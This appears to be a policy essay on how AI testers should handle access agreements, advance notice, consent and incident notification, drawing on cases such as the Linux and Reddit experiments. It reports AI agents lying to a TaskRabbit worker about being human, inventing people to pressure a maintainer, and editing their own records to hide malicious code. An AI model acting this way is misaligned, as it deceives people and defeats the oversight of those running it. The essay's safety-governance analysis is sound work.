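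Anthropic can make METR remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, and Anthropic decides what falls into them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

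OpenAI divided the work among Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 16 November). Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

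Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the individuals who come in. They can request more access, and Transluce will publish a record of those requests and which ones OpenAI declined. OpenAI sees the report before release and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. The full version of the report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

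*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition that Apollo accepted. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. OpenAI also may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

| | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
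|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's models, risks, incidents and safety practices | A set subject for each assessor; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more access |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo and Transluce publish their own reports, but Transluce can't include results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, which Anthropic applies | Confidential or non-public information, a broader class |
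| What employees say | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
| Delay | METR's November report came out a week after its work ended | OpenAI sees Transluce's report first, and can ask assessors to delay publication |
| Comment on the limits | METR can criticise redactions publicly | Apollo and Transluce can explain how the limits affected their conclusions |

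As written, Anthropic's terms are clearly better for the tester. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable, but describes the pilot as a first step and expects a more complete assessment with deeper access in early 2027. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI ran the pilot voluntarily and with credible partners, but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge.

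Narrow categories can still cover a great deal. On 5 November METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed four developers at once earlier in the year, recorded no redaction of information important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

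Liam Byrne, chair of a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted November report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She wrote that the redacted material could help other developers move faster, and accepted that its absence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied that day in a letter with the same title. He acknowledged the case for not publishing the material and asked to see it in confidence by 11 December.

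METR's report was about the pace of research, and nobody's computer was at risk. The rule about internal-only models poses a greater risk to outsiders. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If Transluce found a similar model misbehaving, it could tell OpenAI and the board committee but could not publish the result. Transluce's summary of its terms mentions no exception for urgent danger to a third party, and leaves open whether Transluce could warn the third party privately.

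Before signing a confidentiality agreement, testers should ask for this exception, which can be very narrow. It would let the tester tell an affected company that an agent has reached its systems, when this happened and what to block, if the developer has not warned the company within a few hours. The tester would not need to disclose anything about the model's architecture or training. Testers who lack the resources to draft terms from scratch could start from AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions, which Transluce will use to document the conditions of its pilot.

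### Researchers who have no agreement

Most people who test released models accept the terms of service without negotiating, and large developers' terms generally forbid users to bypass safety measures. Anthropic makes an exception for work it has approved. But to the developer's automated systems, a safety researcher probing the filters looks much like a criminal seeking malware.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, that fear of suspension or a lawsuit was discouraging researchers from testing AI models. They asked developers to promise not to sue over research that followed the usual rules for disclosing vulnerabilities (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). To stop criminals from claiming the same protection, developers could let independent bodies such as universities vouch for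 researchers. They could also offer a proper appeal to anyone suspended by mistake.

The technical promise probably matters more from day to day. An automated filter can close a tester's account in seconds and end the study, whereas a lawsuit is slow, expensive and embarrassing for the company that brings it.

By 2026, developers' broadest commitment to protect outside testers was in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 and Meta declined to sign. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public, and they must follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business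 days. But developers select these evaluators from among applicants, so the code may not protect someone who tests a model through an ordinary account without being selected.

Other schemes fill some of the gap. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to report security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Any company can adopt it, but it covers only systems that company owns or controls. Some developers pay for particular findings. OpenAI has offered $25,000 for a single prompt that defeats all its biological safeguards, but it picked the participants and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Such an offer is of little use to a researcher who wants to choose the question and publish the answer.

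Researchers who find a flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure, a practice the AI field borrowed from software security. They tell the developer privately, allow a fixed time for a repair and then publish. In 2023, for example, Milad Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it output text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later.

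In 2025, Longpre and a larger group addressed the shortcomings of this practice in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They used the term "flaw disclosure" because many important AI problems, such as dangerous medical advice, are not security vulnerabilities and fall outside the older programmes. They proposed a standard report form, disclosure programmes with a wider remit and legal protection, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. A shared system would help because a trick that works on one company's model often works on another's. Without it, researchers have to find the right address at each company and hope somebody reads the message.

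All of this happens after the test. Neither a safe harbour nor coordinated disclosure normally requires a researcher to announce a test beforehand. That is right for most research, since typing questions into a chatbot endangers nobody. Advance notice makes sense when the test itself could do damage, for instance because an agent will have some access to the internet.

### Would notice spoil the test?

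Many testers would object that a developer who knows about a test can prepare for it. The developer could patch the weakness the tester plans to probe and leave similar ones alone, or recognise the tester's account and supply a better-behaved model than the public gets. Meta did something similar in April 2025, when it entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and released a different version. Meta had labelled the entry as experimental, but many readers took the score to describe the released model.

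A developer could also obstruct the test by delaying access or narrowing the scope until little of interest remains, or it could punish the tester. In the winter of 2023 to 2024, the image-generation company Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen, who had been showing that its system reproduced frames from well-known films. The bans followed Southen's findings, not an advance notice, but a researcher deciding whether to announce a test will reasonably consider such cases.

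For testers with special access, the most likely punishment is not being invited back by the developer. A similar concern affected some of METR's drafting at OpenAI. Gyges (2026) goes much further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic socially, has too few staff, and could lose any authority it has there if Anthropic chose to take it away. The point about authority seems right for any voluntary arrangement. But keeping individual tests secret would not solve that problem, because METR would still depend on Anthropic for access.

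A developer can learn what might go wrong without learning what the tester is trying to find out, and this is the best reply to the objection. To judge whether the clinic test is safe, the developer needs to know about the sandbox, its internet connection, the monitor and the person who can stop the run, but not where the flag is or how the tester will score the result. Developers already accept this separation in principle. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent lab work as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods.

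Secrecy also protects the tester less than it seems to. When a researcher tests a model through the developer's API, every prompt passes through the developer's servers, so a developer bent on spotting testers could often do so from the traffic, even without notice. Staying silent therefore helps mainly until the first run. If the researcher has downloaded the model, the developer can't see the test or tamper with it, but it also can't stop a runaway agent, so advance notice does little harm or good.

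Suppose a university group has found a prompt that gets past a released model's filters. It wants to know whether the model could then carry out the attack on the made-up clinic. The group has no agreement with the developer. Three working days before the first run, it sends this to the developer's security team:

> Between 8 and 19 March we will run up to 200 sessions in which an agent using your model tries to break into a simulated company network on our own machines. The agent can download files from one public code-sharing site, and our firewall blocks everything else. If the agent tries to connect elsewhere or to post anything, the session ends automatically. One of us, reachable on the number below, will watch every session and can stop them all within a minute. If an agent reaches a real system, we will call you within the hour. We will store any working attack code offline. We will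 send you our findings 30 business days before we publish them.

The developer now knows the hazard, the precautions and whom to call, but not that the target is a clinic, which software the clinic runs, what the trick prompt is or how the group will measure success. It could tighten all its filters for two weeks in March, but that would annoy paying customers and would not reliably stop a prompt it has never seen.

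The group has also left out its account names, which is the hardest choice in the notice. With the names, the developer could cut off a runaway agent at once and keep its automated systems from suspending the accounts mid-test. But it could also give those accounts special treatment. One compromise is to leave the names with a third party both sides trust, perhaps the university's research office, which would have to be reachable at night and release them as soon as an agent escaped.

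Alternatively, the group can name the accounts and check for special treatment. It would send the same harmless questions from a named account and an undisclosed one, repeating them many times because a model's answers vary even without special treatment. A consistent difference would suggest that the developer was treating the named account differently. The check could miss special treatment limited to dangerous requests, because the group should not send those from an undisclosed account, which nobody can cut off.

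Before writing to the developer, the group can also file a dated copy of its full plan with the research office. If the developer fixes the relevant weakness soon afterwards, the copy will show what the group had planned to test. It also keeps the group from quietly changing its question after seeing the results.

Sometimes a tester can't honestly describe a test's risks without revealing the test itself, as when a researcher plans to train away a model's refusal to help with dangerous viruses. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer has to provide the retraining tools and will see the training examples, so there is little left to keep secret. In that case, the tester should give fuller notice and rely on a right to publish agreed beforehand.

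A notice does not need a reply, so the university group can go ahead if it hears nothing. If the developer replies that the firewall might not distinguish some posts to the code-sharing site from downloads, because both use the same kind of request, the group should fix the problem before it starts. If the developer objects only that its terms forbid the test, it has identified no danger to anyone, but it can still close the group's accounts, and a group outside any safe harbour would have little recourse. Developers that want to hear about risky tests need to promise first that they won't punish the people who tell them. Without that promise, careful researchers will lose their accounts for giving notice that careless ones won't bother to give.

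## What should people and organisations outside the test be told?

A tester always knows which developer to contact, but it may not know which other companies or people the model will reach. Even when it does know, it may worry that warning them would ruin the test. Security firms and university researchers have faced both problems for decades, and AI testers can learn a lot from them.

### How security testers get permission

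In a penetration test, the owner of a system has testers try to break into it. The owner authorises the test in writing and agrees on rules of engagement with the testers. These set out the scope, the permitted methods and hours, how the testers must handle any private data they find, and whom each side should call if something breaks. The US standards agency NIST published a template for such rules in its 2008 guide to security testing. If a real clinic volunteered its booking system for the clinic test, the rules might let the agent attack between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., forbid it to write to staff, and end the run if the system slowed down.

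The signed authorisation has to come from someone entitled to give it. In 2019 Iowa's court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test its courthouses, and sheriff's deputies arrested two Coalfire employees in one of them at night. The pair had a letter of authorisation from the state, but the sheriff maintained that the county owned the building and that the state therefore had no right to authorise a break-in. Prosecutors charged the two with burglary and did not drop the case until the following January.

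Computer systems have overlapping owners too. The clinic may rent its server from a hosting company whose other customers share the same equipment. Cloud companies used to require customers to apply before each penetration test. Microsoft dropped that requirement for its Azure service in 2017, and Amazon now lets customers test many of its services unannounced. Both publish standing rules that forbid, for example, flooding a service with traffic, and Amazon still requires prior approval for some riskier simulations. Anyone testing an AI on rented machines should check these rules even if they own the target, because if the agent strays, the hosting company will see what looks like a customer committing a crime.

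Some penetration tests check whether the defenders notice an attack, so telling the defenders would defeat the purpose. NIST's guide allows for tests without the IT staff's knowledge, provided that senior management knows and has approved. The European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework for testing banks similarly has a small control team inside the bank that knows about the test and can halt it, for instance if the defenders are about to shut down a payment system in response.

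Companies that send their own staff fake phishing emails rely on the same idea. In the comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader pointed out that employees don't individually consent to these emails. Another replied that someone senior will have approved the exercise, and that staff have probably accepted terms for using the company's systems.

An organisation's managers can agree to a test that deceives their own staff, but not to one that deceives outsiders, such as a bank's customers or a volunteer who maintains software the bank uses. When AISI's agent invented people to pressure a software maintainer in July 2026, nobody with any responsibility for the maintainer knew about the test.

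### Consent, deception and debriefing

Research on people starts from individual consent. The Belmont Report of 1979, the main American statement of this principle, says that people should have the opportunity to choose what happens to them. The Menlo Report of 2012 applied Belmont's principles to research on computers and networks, and added respect for law and the public interest.

Researchers can sometimes study people without their consent. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, explains the usual conditions in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The risk should be no greater than that of daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the answer should be worth having. As soon as possible afterwards, the researchers must debrief the participants by telling them about the study, explaining why they did not ask for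 consent, and letting them withdraw their data. If the research takes place inside a community, Hurst would also require permission from whoever looks after it, such as a school's administration or a forum's moderators.

An ethics board may never review a cyber test of an AI model, because the tester is studying the model and not the people it interacts with. But the model can still deceive those people and waste their time. Hurst's conditions are a good guide for AI testers even when no rule requires them. Two university experiments went wrong largely because the researchers didn't follow these conditions.

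### Linux and Reddit

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether reviewers of changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, would catch harmful code that looked like a helpful repair. They sent in patches, or proposed changes, under false names. The university's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering* (2021) counts four, one of which turned out to be valid. Reviewers stopped them all before they reached the kernel. One reviewer had spent time mentoring someone who seemed to be a struggling newcomer.

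The dispute broke out the following April, over patches unrelated to the experiment. The same research group submitted some poor patches in good faith, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases, mistook them for part of the experiment. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*, he banned the entire university from contributing. Kernel developers then reviewed about 190 of the university's earlier patches again, and the Linux Foundation's advisory board thanked 85 of the developers for the work.

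The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. Cook (2021) welcomed the apology on behalf of the kernel developers, and the two groups began planning to mentor researchers who want to contribute. Machek (2021), another kernel developer, asked on the project's mailing list whether the kernel community also owed an apology, since it had told people that honest patches from the university were submitted in bad faith.

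Three bad patches did very little damage themselves. Most of the harm came afterwards, when nobody could tell which of the university's other contributions to trust. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines*, developers have agreed to receive good-faith patches but not deliberately flawed ones, and researchers must now get each developer's explicit agreement before experimenting on them. A malicious patch from an agent under test would break the same rules, even if the tester never meant the agent to send one.

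The University of Zurich's experiment was larger and more personal. Between November 2024 and March 2025, its researchers used AI to write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Decoder puts the total at 1,783 comments. The accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A second AI guessed users' age, ethnicity and politics from their past posts so that the comments could be tailored to them. In their instructions to this AI, the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions.

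A university ethics committee had looked at the plan and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The advice wasn't binding, and the researchers broke the forum's rule against AI-written comments. By contrast, the University of Minnesota's *Research Involving Human Participants* lets the review board refuse a study outright, but that power only helps if the university thinks the study counts as research on people. According to a kernel developer commenting at LWN, Minnesota maintained that the Linux experiment didn't count.

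According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the forum's users learned about the Zurich experiment in April 2025 from their moderators, who had already been arguing with the researchers for more than a month. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. The university at first defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal, but the researchers soon decided not to publish. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

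Hurst would have required the moderators' authorisation and a debriefing. She also admits that, on an ethics committee, she might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as a trauma therapist. Anyone asked to approve a test of a capable agent will find its behaviour even harder to foresee, because the agent may act without the review that the Zurich researchers gave each comment before posting it. A moderator or maintainer who agrees to a test should therefore set limits on conduct, such as no invented life stories and no private messages, and keep the power to end the test.

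### Agents that wrote to strangers

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC Evals, which later became METR, tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. In one run, ARC Evals gave the model a false name, a debit card with $250 on it, and an account on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The model had to get a human to open an account for it with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots.

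ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* reports that the model offered $20 and a worker opened the account. When a further CAPTCHA blocked the login, a researcher replaced the model's reasoning with a hint to ask the worker again. The worker helped, then asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one, and replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the next puzzle as well, and received a five-star review and a tip. By then the CAPTCHA had expired, and the researcher ended the run to avoid troubling the worker further.

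This was a fairly careful test. ARC Evals had no browsing tool yet, so the researcher carried out every click and message by hand and could have stopped at any point. The worker got paid, and ARC Evals removed the worker's name from the published record. But the researcher passed on the lie about the vision impairment, and ARC Evals supplied the false name. The account mentions no debriefing, which would have taken only one more message. ARC Evals could also have hired someone who had agreed to take part in a study with some details held back.

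Online critics at the time objected that testers had used an uninformed person, and asked whether the machines had been cut off from the internet. One suggested that testers commit in advance to stopping this kind of work once models became dangerous enough, which would protect outsiders without consulting them. The idea of asking communities first has come mainly from online communities and the people who study them.

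By 2025, AI agents were writing and sending their own messages. The nonprofit Sage runs AI Village, a public experiment in which several agents with internet-connected computers pursue a shared goal for hours at a time. The organisers want to see what agents do by themselves, and the project's blog says they strongly avoid intervening. Over two weeks in autumn 2025, four of the agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained errors or made-up claims. Most of the addresses were also wrong or made up, so many of the emails never arrived.

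On Christmas Day the organisers told the agents to perform random acts of kindness. One agent extracted the email address of Rob Pike, a creator of the Go programming language, from a public code change and sent him a long thank-you letter. Pike was furious and said so publicly. Adam Binksmith, who helped create the project, said the organisers had now told the agents not to send unsolicited email and probably should have done so earlier. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs the episode from the project's public logs. Willison thinks the organisers had worried too much about errors in the emails, and that the real problem was letting agents take up strangers' time with no human review.

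He's right about that. In its letter to Pike, the agent disclosed that it was an AI system and that its conversations were published online by default. This was more honest than the message to the TaskRabbit worker, but the disclosure reached Pike only after the agent had taken up his time. The same goes for the emails in Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. One came from an agent that had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10, under rules against forging documents and using its operator's identity. It truthfully introduced itself as an AI, but Schneier hadn't asked for the email.

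The letter to Pike also named the model, Claude Opus 4.5, more prominently than Sage, and some people blamed Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the project. An agent's messages should name the organisation running it and include a way to contact a person there.

### Whom can a tester ask?

If the tester picks a system as a target, it can get the owner's authorisation. If it intends an agent to deceive particular people, it can get their consent, or their employer's if the deception is confined to their work. It is less clear who can give permission when a test affects a whole community.

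Soon after the Minnesota affair, a group of researchers studying open-source projects got consent from each project's leader, put a prominent notice on its public page and published figures only for whole projects, not individuals. Their report, *Individual context-free online community health indicators fail to identify open source software sustainability* (2023), says the largest project had more than 1,200 contributors, so asking each of them would have been impractical. Some participants thought even these precautions were more than the study needed.

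*Should I Get Involved?* (2022) asks whether a few members of a group can consent for everyone else. The answer depends on what the others stand to lose. A project leader can reasonably let researchers count contributions, or let a clearly labelled agent submit one harmless repair, but can't reasonably allow an agent to lie to a particular volunteer.

Many communities have already answered some of these questions. The scientific software project FiPy, in its *AI Policy*, requires contributors to disclose any use of agents and wants a human to oversee replies to reviewers' comments. webpack's *AI Policy* calls unreviewed AI output an "extractive contribution" because it leaves maintainers with the work of reviewing it. Testers can find such rules in a few minutes and should treat them as a refusal of unsupervised agents.

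Asking people can also burden them. The kernel's guidelines discourage even surveys, since developers already get too much email, and *Worse Than Spam* (2017) warns that developers may change how they use GitHub if researchers' messages feel like spam. Before the clinic test, sending one message to the code-sharing site's security team is better than sending ten thousand to its users.

| Who could be affected | What the tester can do beforehand |
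|---|---|
| The owner of a system chosen as a target | Get written authorisation and agree on rules of engagement |
| People the agent is meant to deceive | Get their consent, leaving out the date and details if necessary |
| A community whose space the agent will use openly | Get permission from its moderators or maintainers, and post a notice |
| A service the agent will pass through | Send notice with dates, addresses and a contact who can stop the run |
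| Anyone else on the internet | Block the agent from reaching them |

The last row covers most of the people and companies that agents harmed in 2026. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that an agent affects anyone who receives its email or whose account it alters, and that finding and notifying all of them is difficult even for an ordinary business agent. It is not feasible for a test agent with unrestricted internet access. General public notice doesn't solve the problem either. A clinic can't prepare for an unspecified test by an unnamed organisation in March, and its failure to object doesn't mean it has consented to a break-in.

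So the tester has to keep the agent away from these people. One easy step is to use web addresses ending in ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve so that no real organisation can own them. If a reserved name would make the exercise too obvious, the tester can buy an ordinary address for its invented clinic, so that an agent looking for the clinic online finds the tester's own machine. A real business might still share the clinic's name, so the firewall matters more. AISI says it will no longer allow internet access in cyber tests by default and will instead justify it each time.

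### When surprise is the point

Both university groups thought that asking first would have ruined their experiments. The University of Minnesota researchers wrote in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that, if asked, the maintainers "would be on the lookout for the hypocrite patches". According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the Zurich researchers told the moderators that revealing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They have a point, because real attackers don't announce themselves, and a review process that works only when reviewers expect trouble isn't much protection.

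The Minnesota researchers only needed the reviewers not to know which patch was false. They could have gone to the kernel's advisory board and then asked reviewers whether they would accept one or two deceptive patches sometime in the next year. Few people would stay suspicious for that long. A commenter at Retraction Watch, borrowing from the philosopher Sissela Bok, suggested something similar for Reddit. If a deception has to be secret, researchers can ask people beforehand whether they would accept deceptions of that type. The reviewers who agree may well be more careful than those who refuse, so the study would probably overstate how well reviewers catch false patches. The researchers could disclose this in the paper and still publish it.

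Testers can sometimes use old records instead of live conversations. OpenAI tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of posts from r/ChangeMyView, and the forum's moderators contrasted this with what Zurich had done. Testing on a copy can't show how the original poster would have reacted in a live argument, but it doesn't leave the forum's members wondering which of their past opponents were machines.

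Most tests of capable agents don't depend on outsiders being surprised. AISI wanted to know whether its agents could solve a cyber range, and it didn't need a real maintainer's reaction to find out. In the clinic test, a tester who only wants to know whether the agent can reach the database can block outgoing email. A tester who wants to know whether the agent can trick a receptionist can hire people to play receptionists for a month, tell them that some of the messages will be false, and mix those in with routine ones.

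An agent with internet access might find a public announcement of its own test, though, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. This is a reason to keep any public statement general until the test is over and to notify the code-sharing site privately, but not to withhold notice from it.

If no substitute for a test will do and the people concerned would probably say no, the tester shouldn't run it on them. Expecting a refusal is not a good enough reason to avoid asking, because it would excuse testers from asking whenever people were likely to object.

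### What to say after an incident

Some people harmed in the 2026 incidents waited days to hear about them, and others waited months. Testers have little official guidance on what to tell those harmed. The slides for NIST's *AI Incident Response* include the question of whether existing guidance on computer incidents is sufficient for AI, and the first proposed project is about attacks on AI systems rather than attacks by them.

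Suppose the agent in the clinic test has broken into the real clinic. The tester rings the clinic and sends this within the hour:

> At 02:14 today an AI agent we were testing got into your online booking system and copied about 340 patient records. We stopped it at 02:31. It used the password for the account "reception2", so please change that password now and block the addresses listed below. We have locked the copied records away and will not open or delete them until we have spoken to you. We do not yet know whether the agent changed any bookings. You can reach the person in charge at any hour on the number below. To check that this message is genuine, ring our main switchboard on the number given on our website. Our reference is 0312-A. We will write again by 6 p.m.

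The message starts with what happened and what the clinic can do about it, because the password may still work. It includes what the tester doesn't know. It also gives the clinic a way to check the sender, since an unexpected email about a break-in, with a number to ring, looks like a scam. A little-known tester might do better to go through someone the victim already trusts, as AISI did when it worked with GitHub to notify the users its agent had contacted.

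The message omits any claim that the agent mistook the clinic for part of the exercise. That claim may be true, and it would sound reassuring, but Anthropic made a similar statement about Claude in July 2026 and later had to retreat from it. The clinic needs to know what the agent did, and the tester can explain why once it has evidence.

The reference number is there so the clinic can ask about this particular break-in, complain about it or claim its costs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found that effects on third parties were plain in 30 of the items it examined, but that the people affected rarely got notice, an identifier for the agent's action or a way to challenge it.

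A second message should list whatever the agent may have left behind, because processes it started can continue after it stops. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) study this problem in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* to make scoring more accurate. They replayed fixed sequences of actions in which an agent asked a service to change some data and the service did so a moment later. In all 150 replays with a delay, the score taken when the agent stopped differed from the eventual result. They propose an "open-effects record" that lists every operation or resource that could still matter after a run, with its current status.

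The same list would be useful to a victim. AISI's agent sent people files through an online transfer service and tried to plant instructions where other people's AI coding tools might pick them up. Someone could open one of those files weeks later. For each file or instruction, the tester should say whether they have removed it, know it is still there, or can't tell.

Before removing anything, the tester should save a copy for the people affected. When someone publicly challenged AISI's agent over its malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so a maintainer who returned to the page might have found a misleading record. The tester's own transcripts can also mislead, since METR found falsified passages in some of OpenAI's. The tester should offer to compare its transcripts with the victim's logs, which is the best check available.

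Anyone the agent deceived also needs a debriefing. The maintainer in AISI's case should be told which people in the conversation were invented, who was running them, and what the agent was trying to get. The tester should then ask the maintainer before publishing anything that identifies them. Minnesota's researchers withheld their flawed patches while they sought the reviewers' consent, because the patches would have let readers identify the reviewers.

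Some victims will remain unknown however hard the tester looks. A public report is the only notification they will get, so it has to contain enough detail for them to tell that they were affected. For example, the owners of the systems that ran Claude Mythos 5's harmful package could check whether they were affected if the report gave the package's name, version number and the hour it was available. They could not do this if the report said only that a model had published harmful software.

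## When must a government be told or consulted?

As of December 2026, a tester that has told the clinic about a test usually doesn't have to tell a government too. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States put their reporting duties on developers, and the American ones cover far fewer incidents than a victim would expect. None of these laws requires anyone to tell a government about a risky test before running it.

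That kind of notice is different from giving a government the model for its own tests, and from reporting an incident. In the clinic example, the developer might lend the model to American officials in February, say nothing about the nonprofit's test in March, and report the break-in in April. The officials would have learned a lot about the model's hacking skills but nothing about the nonprofit's sandbox.

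### Giving Washington a model before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to advanced models. It directed federal agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that a developer can then ask the government whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for those 30 days in their release schedules.

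If outside testers count as trusted partners, officials would have a say in who tests a model early, but not in whether those testers may connect it to the internet. This would be the closest thing in the American rules to consulting a government about outside testing.

The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. According to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, companies can choose when and how to take part, though a company that declines may face criticism if its model later harms national security. The scheme builds on the voluntary testing agreements that developers already had with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

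A developer that does take part may not learn much. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the government will share results only "as appropriate", and that the order sets no deadline for a response. If officials noticed that a model was unusually good at escaping from sandboxes, for example, the developer might not hear of it in time to warn other organisations testing it.

The White House finished the framework by its August deadline, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. In Stanciuc (2026), *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, an official says that talks on the next steps had begun. The tests cover only cyber abilities, and taking part remains voluntary. The administration declined to publish the framework, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. So outsiders can't check whether it sets any safety conditions for the government's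 own tests, such as a rule about internet access. This secrecy is odd, since a government institute in Britain had just had its own incident. Even if the questions in a hacking test need to stay classified, the government could publish any rules for containing the agent.

### Washington, London and who tests first

In September 2026 the voluntary system ran into a dispute between allies. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI typically tests such models before release, but Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold these models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, summarises that report and traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic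 had not submitted to AISI.

A senior American official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Washington's request, as reported, concerned which government would test first. AISI's accident in July would have been a better reason for caution, but the official did not mention it. A government could reasonably ask a foreign tester to show that it had fixed its network controls before receiving another model with the filters off.

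On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, and that developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble at home. A Reuters report in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), describes the change as a sign of a softer stance on international safety work. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented.

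Much of this rests on unnamed sources, and neither company confirmed the September request when Kelly asked. But if the reports are right, a request with no legal force was enough to keep a close ally from testing important models before release. The order of testing also matters because outside testers already get very little time. If Washington takes up to 30 days first and the release date doesn't move, the next tester has a strong incentive to skip preparations such as checking the sandbox.

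### Who has to report the break-in at the clinic?

Incident reporting is the one area where governments have passed binding rules. Suppose, for example, that the nonprofit's agent breaks into the real clinic and copies 340 patient records, but nobody is hurt. The clinic is in Ireland, and the nonprofit runs the agent on rented machines in New York. The developer is a large Californian company that has signed the EU's code of practice, and its model is big enough for all the laws below to apply.

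Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code of Practice is voluntary, but regulators will presume that a developer following it complies with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign the Code must still report incidents and show in some other way that it is meeting this duty.

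Under the Code, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for less urgent cases, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The first report can be incomplete as long as the developer records what is missing. Developers report to the European Commission and national authorities and send follow-ups until the incident is resolved, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

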